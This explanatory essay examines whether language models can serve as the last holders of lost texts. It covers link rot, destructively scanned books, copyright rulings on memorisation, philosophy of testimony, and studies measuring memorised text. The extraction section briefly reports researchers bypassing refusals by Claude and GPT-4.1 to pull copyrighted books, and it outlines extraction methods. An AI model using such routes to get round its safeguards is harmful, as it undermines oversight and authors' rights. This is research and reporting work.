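# Verifying what a language model claims about sources that no longer exist

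## What does it mean for a model to be the last holder of a text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer builds it from training data, a collection of web pages, books, code and other documents that can run to trillions of words. Some of those documents later disappear, as when a website shuts down, a publisher deletes old articles, or a company pulps a book after scanning it. If the model can still produce information from a document that nobody can read anymore, the model is in effect the document's last holder. Nobody can then check the model's output against the original.

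When a model is the last holder of a text, the text is a lost source, meaning that it once existed but nobody can now consult it because someone destroyed it, deleted it or closed it to readers. A text closed to readers may still exist. For example, a historian can't read a scan in a company's private files, but a court could order the company to produce it.

### How a model holds a text

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually came next in the data. A text remains in the weights as its effect on these numbers, mixed with the effects of everything else in the training data, rather than as a separate document.

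The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could follow a given text. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

The log-probability of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and it is the sum of the values for the individual tokens:

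log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to about −2.8. If one of the four has a probability of 0.01 instead, the total falls to about −6.7. A total closer to zero means that the model's predictions fit the text better. They can fit well because the text was in the training data or because it is the kind of sentence anyone might have written.

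Many chatbots can search the web and base their answers on pages that a reader can open. In parametric recall, a model answers from its weights alone, with no search or supplied document. The blog post *Are You in the Weights?* explains "in the weights" the same way. LLMpedia's *Web archives* is an example of parametric recall. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generated this encyclopedia article without retrieval, and it carries a notice that it may contain errors.

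The notice is needed because sampling always produces text, whether or not the model has retained anything of the document. If training left a strong trace, the most likely continuation may be what the document said, but if it left none, the result is a confabulation, a fluent and specific claim with no source behind it (many papers call this a hallucination). Scholars use the same ability deliberately to restore damaged inscriptions. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) reviews methods in which a model fills each gap in a tablet or manuscript with the signs that best fit the surrounding text. The scholars know that these signs are inferred because they can see where the gaps are. A chatbot's answer about a vanished newspaper, by contrast, may switch from recall to inference between clauses without marking the change.

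### Four claims in one answer

Suppose a model claims that a weekly newspaper reported in March 1931 that the town's mill had closed, and it quotes a sentence from the article. No copies of the newspaper survive. The model's answer contains four claims that need different evidence.

The first claim to check is that the source existed. A press directory, a library catalogue or a footnote in an older book could settle that. The model's answer is not enough, since models also cite works that never existed. To check the substance of the report, a historian would look for a summary by someone who read the article. The exact words are harder to verify, because hundreds of sentences would fit the gist and the newspaper printed only one of them. Verifying the quotation therefore requires a copy of the article, or a quotation by someone who had a copy. Even a perfect match would not prove that the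 article was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that models can complete passages that do not count as part of their training data under the usual test of overlapping words.

Whether the report was true is a separate matter. The mill's ledgers or a census could show that it closed in 1931 even if the model invented the newspaper. The newspaper may also have existed and printed a rumour. A researcher who confirms the closure from the ledgers may feel that the model has passed a test, but the model could have learned the date from a local history and attached it to the wrong newspaper, or to one that never existed.

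### How sources disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measures how much of the web has been lost. Pew sampled pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages, and tried to open them. Of the pages from 2013, 38% no longer worked a decade later. Across the whole period, 25% no longer worked. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, divides that 25% into two groups: 16% of pages had disappeared from sites that still worked, so there is still a publisher to ask about them, and 9% had disappeared along with their entire domain.

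A dead link does not mean that the source is lost, because someone may have archived the page. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of saved pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that had a saved copy, so roughly one page in ten had vanished by this measure. Another 18% were still live but had no saved copy. The analysis did not cover smaller archives, and it relied on the status codes that servers returned, so it counted an error page as live if the server reported success.

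Even one in ten overestimates the share of pages that could survive only in a model. Pew drew much of its sample from Common Crawl, which developers use heavily as training data. Common Crawl keeps the content of the pages it collects, so it probably still has a copy of any page that reached a model that way, even if the original site is gone.

Academic material also moves and disappears. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compared 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021 and found that about 27% of addresses turned over each year. At that rate about a fifth remain after five years, though a document may still exist at a new address. The study also estimated that each crawl had captured only 46% of what it could have reached. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from such crawls, included a check of whether sampled PDFs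 were still at their recorded addresses. On 3 August 2026, just 23% of the records returned an identical file, though cautious download limits lowered that figure somewhat. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) identified 824 defunct repositories, of which 680 had snapshots in the Wayback Machine, though a snapshot of a repository's front page need not include the papers.

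Sometimes a publisher removes every edition of a work at once, as the CIA did in February 2026 when it took down its World Factbook and redirected every page to a closure notice. The Internet Archive still has copies, including the yearly files of the whole site that the CIA published up to 2020. Willison (2026) downloaded the 2020 file and put that edition back online.

News publishers are now making such rescues harder. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, examined robots.txt files, which list what automated visitors, or crawlers, may fetch from a website. In January 2026 they found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. By May they had found 382, of which 342 were local, and 93% of the whole sample was in the United States. Heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports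 this as a rise of more than 50%, which probably overstates the change, because Deck and Tameez checked additional sites by hand for the second count and added crawlers to their list. Crawlers can also ignore a robots.txt file, since it doesn't block access.

The publishers say they worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive as training data. None had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened, although Reddit, in a report that Willison quotes, said in 2025 that it had caught AI companies doing so with its own pages. The blocked articles are still on the publishers' sites, but they are as vulnerable as the 18% of Pew's pages that are live but unsaved. If a newspaper closes and its site goes offline, a model trained on its articles may outlast every copy that a reader could have used to check the model.

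### Books cut up for scanning

The same problem can arise with printed books. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a programme called Project Panama. Price (2026), excerpting the Washington Post's *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions of Books*, quotes an internal document describing it as an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world". In destructive scanning, a machine cuts off the book's spine, the loose pages run through a fast scanner, and the paper is discarded. Saueurs, in *Project Panama*, reports that Anthropic sought a vendor to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. 404 Media hid a tracking device in an order and found that Amazon does the same kind of work at a site in Las Vegas (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*).

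One federal court has found it lawful in the United States to scan purchased books and destroy the originals. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the June 2025 ruling, explains that converting the books to digital form was fair use because Anthropic did not redistribute the files. The judge also gave weight to the destruction of the originals, since it meant the number of copies did not grow. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* quotes the passage in which he wrote that "One replaced the other". SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) concludes that a company that scanned a book without damaging it and kept the original would have had a weaker legal argument.

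Nobody has identified a scanned book that was the last copy of its text. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'*, that none of the company's programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. The court documents do not indicate that any rare books were destroyed, according to *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, and SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable sourcing for the viral story that sole surviving eighteenth-century texts were shredded. One bookseller, quoted by FlowingData, said the anonymous bulk orders never included very rare books without an ISBN, the number publishers have printed on books since about 1970. The book that 404 Media followed to Las Vegas was rare, but several copies of a rare book usually survive.

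This is weaker reassurance than it looks. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, points out that no record lists which titles were taken, so an outsider could not prove that a book had been lost. Still, a scanned book seems unlikely to survive only in the model's weights. Anthropic kept its digital library "as a permanent, general-purpose resource", according to the court ruling quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. If one of the scanned books was the last copy, readers can't access its text, but a complete scan should exist.

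### The case for keeping the weights

The best-known argument for treating models as archives is a 2025 post by Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, on his blog, antirez. The web loses pages every year, and Sanfilippo thinks trying to preserve all of it will fail because the work is expensive and earns nothing. A large model already contains a compressed version of much of the web, and even if that version is "imprecise, hallucinated, lacking", it is "better than nothing". His example is DeepSeek V3, a model whose weights anyone can download. He asks people to make sure that released weights do not get lost, and also to support the Internet Archive.

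It is hard to dispute that keeping the files costs little, but the claim that they are "better than nothing" is more doubtful. The comparison is with lossy compression, which discards detail from an image file to save space. A badly compressed photograph at least looks blurred, whereas a model's account of a page it retains poorly can be as precise as its account of one it retains well. A reader who cannot tell the two apart may end up with false beliefs about the lost page, which would be worse than having none.

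The weights can disappear as well. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* observes that models available only through a company's servers become inaccessible when the company retires them. thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model that sees significant use for as long as the company exists. However, stored weights are of no use to a historian who cannot query them.

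Sanfilippo gives no example of a text recovered in this way, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no documented case of a model being the only holder of a text. Such a case would be hard to establish, because someone would have to show both that the model's version is right and that no copy survives in any attic, backup or private corpus (including the developer's own training data, unless the developer has deleted it). The clearest proof that the version is right would be a surviving copy, but finding one would mean the model was not the only holder. The most convincing demonstration would probably be if a researcher recorded a model's account of a text believed lost and someone else later found the text.

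### Weighing a claim with odds

Until a copy turns up, the evidence can only make a claim more or less probable. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that the lost weekly reported the mill's closure in March 1931. Before asking the model, a historian who knows the town puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then gives March 1931 as the date. Suppose it would give that date 30% of the time if the newspaper had carried the report, and 5% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

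The result depends heavily on the historian's initial probability. If the historian had started at 1%, the same answer would have raised it only to about 6%.

If the historian asks again and gets the same date, multiplying the odds by 6 a second time is valid only if the second answer is independent of the first, given whether the claim is true. Two answers from the same weights are not independent, so the repeated date does not justify raising the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the model would repeat March 1931 whether or not the newspaper had reported it, the second likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%. A confident tone also has a ratio near 1 if the model's confabulations sound just as confident.

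The 30% and 5% figures here are invented. In practice, someone has to measure them, and can do so directly only on texts that survive.

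## Is the model a copy, a witness or an instrument?

Measuring a model's accuracy on surviving texts treats the model as an instrument, like a thermometer that someone checks against a better one before trusting its readings. A model's claim about a lost source could also be treated as a copy or as a witness's testimony. If the weights contain the text, the output is a copy, and an archivist would authenticate it by asking what it was copied from and whether anyone has altered it. If the model is more like someone who once read the text and now reports it from memory, it is a witness, and a historian would question it and look for corroboration.

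A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. A model may be right about most newspapers but have garbled the sentence a historian wants to quote. It may also have memorized a few texts almost perfectly even if it is usually wrong.

### A copy in the weights

Copyright lawyers have done the most to develop the copy view, because a company that makes or distributes a copy of a book may owe its author money. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define a text as memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorisation happens during training, so on their account a memorised text is in the weights whether or not anyone prompts the model to produce it. They argue that if a model reproduces a long passage, the passage must have been in its weights: "There is nowhere else it could be" (quoted in *the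 rare bug is an existential threat*, 2025).

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning by pointing out that a toothpick also contains today's New York Times, if you measure it in the right units and translate the result. The example is absurd because the instructions for measuring would have to contain the newspaper. Long prompts raise a similar worry, since a researcher who describes a lost article in detail may get the description back. A one-line question that gets a song in reply doesn't raise it, because the question is too short to contain the song.

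The main evidence in GEMA v. OpenAI came from one-line questions. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued over nine song lyrics that were in OpenAI's training data. Its lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for each song's lyrics, with no web search, and the models produced them with some alterations. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court inferred memorisation by comparing the outputs with the original lyrics. It saw no need to identify a separate block of data for each song, and held that lyrics broken into parameters still count as a reproduction. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

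The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. On 31 July 2026, the lower court reached the same conclusion about the music generator Suno, in a judgment that is also not final. The EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the matter, but its first case on generative AI may not. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in November that the questions about training in that case were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the disputed articles.

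In Getty Images v Stability AI, a 2025 case about an image generator, the English High Court instead held that the weights were the product of statistical patterns and not an infringing copy (MediaLaws, *GEMA v OpenAI*). The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* attributes much of the difference to the evidence about prompts and to differences between the two countries' law. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect them to recognise a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Few lost texts would pass that test, since a text that nobody else kept was probably rare in the training data too.

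Cooper, Lemley and others warned in a 2025 paper that if courts treat models as copies, they could order companies to destroy them. A text that survived only in a model would then be lost again.

### Statistics or texts?

Critics of the Munich ruling say that models keep statistics about texts, not the texts themselves. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that nobody can open a model and read a song in it. In a Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) also conclude that training encodes patterns and does not fix an author's expression.

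Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, also argues that models lack the capacity to store entire works word for word. By one estimate, models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 450 megabytes, while training data runs to hundreds of gigabytes or more. Wyczik's conclusion doesn't follow, because 450 megabytes is enough for several hundred novels in plain text. A model must lose the great majority of what it trains on, which makes it less likely that a particular lost page can be recovered, but it could still keep some works whole.

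The distinction between storing statistics and storing a text is also less sharp than the critics suggest. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to each correct token in a passage of 300 tokens. The chance that sampling reproduces the whole passage exactly is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. At 0.99 per token it is about 5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in 10⁹⁰. The weights are only numbers in all three cases, but at 0.999 they amount to instructions for writing out the passage.

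It makes more sense to ask whether a model holds a particular text than whether models hold texts in general. In *Do LLM's store what they're trained on?*, Weinberger (2024) asked ChatGPT for the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick* and got it exactly right. When asked for the opening of Weinberger's own book, *Everything Is Miscellaneous*, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph about iTunes and Flickr that used some of the book's examples and resembled its style. The real opening is about browsing in shops. Weinberger took this as a sign that models keep no copies, but it seems more natural to me to conclude that ChatGPT had retained the opening of *Moby-Dick*, which is all over the web, and had not retained the opening of Weinberger's book.

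The litigants who proved memorisation could authenticate the outputs because they had the originals. In the Suno case, GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times per song, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, and could recognise the outputs that resembled its members' music. A historian with 176 different versions of a lost song would have no original to compare them with.

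Even a good copy can have gaps that nobody would notice. Cooper and Grimmelmann print part of a New York Times investigation of the taxi trade beside GPT-4's version, which follows it almost word for word. GPT-4 left out a sentence reporting that the city had made more than $855 million from taxi medallions and taxes on their sale, and another about Mayor Bill de Blasio continuing the policies. Its text reads smoothly without them. An archivist who doubted a handwritten copy could examine the paper and trace its owners, but a model's weights contain no comparable record of where a passage came from.

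### Can a model testify?

Most of what we know about the past comes from other people, and philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe them. David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust testimony because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. This view, known as reductionism, holds that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that trust is strongest in childhood, before we have had the chance to check a speaker's record. Tyler Burge defends a modern form of Reid's position in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that a hearer may accept what someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), thinks this is too generous and that a hearer must at least watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

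The dispute makes little difference to a model's claim about a lost source. A reductionist would want the model's track record. Burge's default no longer applies when the hearer has a reason for doubt, and anyone who knows that models invent sources has one. Fricker's advice is hard to follow because a confabulation often lacks the vagueness and hesitation that show a person is bluffing.

Some accounts of testimony exclude models. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. A system without intentions cannot do that, so its output would be evidence in the way a footprint is. Whether today's models have anything like intentions is disputed. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), propose a middle category, "quasi-testimony", for machine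 outputs that serve the same purpose as a person's statements.

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good books. The pupils come to know something their teacher doesn't believe, so their knowledge must depend on the reliability of the statement, not on the speaker's state of mind. On this view, a model could pass on knowledge without having beliefs. However, the teacher takes care to repeat what the books contain, whereas a model may produce a sentence from a book or one that only resembles it.

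Questioning a model is also less informative than questioning a person. A witness who claims to have read the weekly's report can describe where they saw it, and the historian can check whether they were in town that year. A model will also answer if asked how it learned of the report, but it has no record of its training to consult, so it may confabulate the explanation too. The historian therefore has to rely mostly on corroboration.

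### Reliability without reasons

People reasonably rely on thermometers, though a thermometer has no intentions and cannot explain its readings. Reliabilists take a similar view of belief. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. On this view, if a model is usually right about a certain kind of text, a reader could be justified in believing its answers about such texts, even if no one understands much about its weights.

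Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he possesses it. Norman suddenly believes, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he seems irrational to believe it. Someone who trusts an untested model is in the same position, even if the model is excellent, because they lack the evidence of reliability that calibration supplies.

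A checker still has to decide which test results count. The model's answer about the mill can be described as an answer about history, about newspapers, or about a small-town weekly from the 1930s, and its accuracy may be different for each. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among such descriptions. For a lost source, the narrowest description is usually the most relevant, but it also has the fewest surviving texts to test the model against.

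### Forgotten evidence

If we dismissed every claim from a model that has no record of its sources, we would have to dismiss most human knowledge too. Few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could say where they learned it. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argues that people don't keep track of their original reasons for their beliefs and would clutter their minds if they tried. He thinks they may reasonably keep a belief unless they come to think that their reasons for it were bad.

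Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) gives the best-known example. Sally read in the New York Times that broccoli is good for her, and she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified, but that it would not be if she had read it in an unreliable tabloid, even though she would feel just as sure. Burge reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory to carry earlier steps forward, but does not need to add a premise that memory is reliable. In Burge's view, memory preserves whatever entitlement the mathematician already had.

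Models train on both the Times and the tabloids, but that is a less serious obstacle to extending this defence to them when the question is what a lost source said. If the claim is only that the weekly printed a certain sentence, the weekly itself is the ideal source, even if it printed nothing but rumours. The danger is that the model learned the sentence from someone else's inaccurate account of the weekly.

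Confabulation is a more serious problem for the defence, which assumes that memory passes on what it received. Human memory sometimes fails at this too. In experiments that Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932), British participants who retold an unfamiliar Native American story replaced its details with familiar ones, turning canoes into boats. But a person who has never read a book will usually admit it if asked for the opening paragraph.

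A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let r be the share of a model's answers that come from recall, a the accuracy of those answers, and g the chance that a confabulated answer happens to be right:

P(right) = r × a + (1 − r) × g

Suppose a model's recalled answers are right 90% of the time and its confabulated ones 5% of the time. If 80% of its answers come from recall, 73% of all answers are right. If only 10% come from recall, the figure falls to 13.5%, even though the model's recall is as accurate as before. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to what a historian faces when asking about an obscure newspaper.

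The defence also fails to show that a reader can rely on the model. Sally's history can justify her own belief about broccoli, but a friend who hears it from her needs their own reasons to believe it. If the friend knows that Sally often makes up facts about food and states them in the same tone as real ones, it would be unreasonable to take her word for it, however good the article she once read. A model's reader is in the friend's position, and could rely on the model's answer without other evidence only if r were high for texts as obscure as the lost one. Whether r is that high depends on how much of such texts the weights retain.

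## How much of a text do the weights retain?

A model's weights consist of individual values called parameters, and the number of parameters limits how much the model can retain. Researchers measure this capacity in bits per parameter. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one possibility out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, they could calculate the fewest bits a model must hold to get as many right as it did, which came to about 2 bits per parameter. This figure measures capacity for facts rather than wording, since a model could give someone's birth date without having kept any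 sentence that contained it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity for arbitrary data. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a token carries 11 bits and the whole sequence 704. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised some of it:

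bits memorised = bits in the data − bits still needed to write out the data with the model's help

As the researchers added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Both figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with different models and found about 0.8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances they got 1 bit, and mixing in seven tokens of junk for every useful one cut the capacity for those facts by a further factor of 20. They estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take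 about a trillion parameters.

Even 3.6 bits leaves little room. Take a model with 70 billion parameters:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 GB

Llama 3.1 70B is a model of this size, and Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 TB of raw text, or 1,900 times what the weights could hold. This ratio overstates the gap, because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 TB, which is under four bits per token and so is plausible only if the text is heavily compressed. The weights could hold about 0.45% of that.

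Training doesn't divide a model's storage capacity evenly among texts, so the only way to find out what a model has kept of a particular text is to test it. An even split would give a 1,000-token newspaper article about 17 bits, which is only enough to pick out one day in the past 300 years.

### Testing for a memorised passage

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a text in the training data and splits them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The researcher gives the model the prefix, and the model continues it, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as memorised.

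Matches much shorter than 50 tokens, or about 37 words, are poor evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages it had trained on and on similar passages written later. When the suffix was only ten tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages was text that was also in the training data.

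Some published figures are based on even shorter matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models given extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this score counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper accepts the paper's longer matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, but a phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in any novel. A historian should likewise give little weight to a match of five words between a model's version of a lost article and a surviving quotation.

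The greedy test can also miss passages that a model has memorised. Probabilistic extraction instead computes the chance that the model would produce the exact suffix, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. A single pass through the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the researcher doesn't need to sample any text. A common threshold for success is 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

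*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* for which Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation and a 14.8% chance of producing a slightly different version. The greedy test, which picks the most likely token at each step, therefore missed the exact text. The chance of producing one of these two or a third close version was about 36%. Across a sample of Wikipedia passages, counting such variations raised the measured share that OLMo 2 32B had memorised from 1.42% to 2.57%.

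*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called near-verbatim recall for whole books. A program finds the longest run of words that the book and the model's output share, then repeats the search in the text before and after it. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. This method excludes nearly all coincidental matches but misses some real recall that is broken up or out of order.

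### What researchers got back from books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They examined 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They applied the probabilistic test throughout each book, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one passing suffix.

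Llama 3.1 70B retained more than any other model, but its coverage was still below 2% for most of the books. No model reached 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help at the chapter breaks, it wrote out the whole *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training and found no memorised text apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

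Models of similar size can differ greatly on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Coverage can also depend on prompt length. Llama's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token one. A historian who has a few pages of an otherwise lost book might benefit from this, but someone who has only the title has no text to use as a prefix.

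Some memorised text also cannot be extracted in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigned to passages from a newer book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages that counted as memorised would take more attempts to produce than anyone could ever make.

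Commercial chatbots are harder to study because their developers don't release the weights or, usually, the token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so their results come from runs in which the researchers bypassed the refusals.

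In most of the experiments on in-copyright books, near-verbatim recall was 10% or less. But Claude reproduced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book near-verbatim, Gemini 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter. None of the four models could start reproducing *The Duchess War*, a self-published romance, or a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

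These scores are low estimates of what the models had memorised, since most come from a single run that began on page one. The researchers got more text out of GPT-4.1 when they restarted it at each chapter. But they had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. If recall was usually 10% or less even for those, it would probably be lower for an ordinary book, and lower still for an issue of a small-town weekly.

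### Why the best-kept texts are seldom lost

A text's trace in the weights fades as the model trains on other texts, unless the text appears again. This is why repetition matters so much. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated finding in research on memorisation.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that control the number of copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages into training data at random, some once and others up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models retained a passage better when it had more copies, and the larger model needed fewer. Retention got worse when the rest of the training data was made five times bigger and the number of copies stayed the same. A given number of copies should therefore have less effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens than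 it did in these experiments.

They also compared popular and unpopular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. When the number of inserted copies was the same, the smaller model retained both kinds about equally well, and the larger one retained the popular books only slightly better. Popularity therefore seems to help mainly because popular books have more copies.

Retention grows slowly with the number of copies. *Merlin* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes the relationship as log-linear, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much as going from ten to 100. Copies with small differences count for about 80% as much as exact ones. Many developers remove duplicates before training, so a text that once appeared on ten websites may have reached the model as a single copy. In one study, removing duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

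A single copy of a text in the training data may leave no usable trace of its wording. Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text with all duplicates carefully removed. With enough training data, the models were no more likely to complete a passage they had seen than one they hadn't. A model can retain a fact without retaining the sentence that stated it, particularly if other documents repeat the fact in different words, but it needs the exact wording to reproduce a quotation.

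Retention may also depend on when a text appears in training, though the evidence conflicts. In the *Hubble* experiments, the final model had forgotten passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, found signs that earlier passages had left a stronger trace than later ones. That model's training used a method that skips some tokens to prevent memorisation, and its recall of even the repeated passages stayed at the level expected without memorisation.

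Models best retain texts that have many copies, and those texts are unlikely to be lost. A newspaper archive that existed on only one website before it vanished could easily have been in the training data only once, which would make it harder to recover from a model.

Exceptions could include a widely copied text that its publisher withdrew, or a notice that a site repeated on thousands of pages before it closed. Such texts could have left a strong trace in the weights, but widely copied ones also tend to survive in web archives, as the CIA's World Factbook did.

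A famous sentence from a lost book might also survive in a model because many other writers quoted it. In their test of Books3, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce passages from the Bible and a Barack Obama speech that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, presumably because it had learned them elsewhere. The historian would then do better to look for the other writers' quotations, which can be dated and compared.

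### Scoring needs the original

None of these measures works on a lost source, because each compares what the model produces, or would produce, with the original text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that using their method to recover a book would require half the book as prompts. It could also take 1,000 attempts to produce each missing passage, and nothing would indicate which output matched the original.

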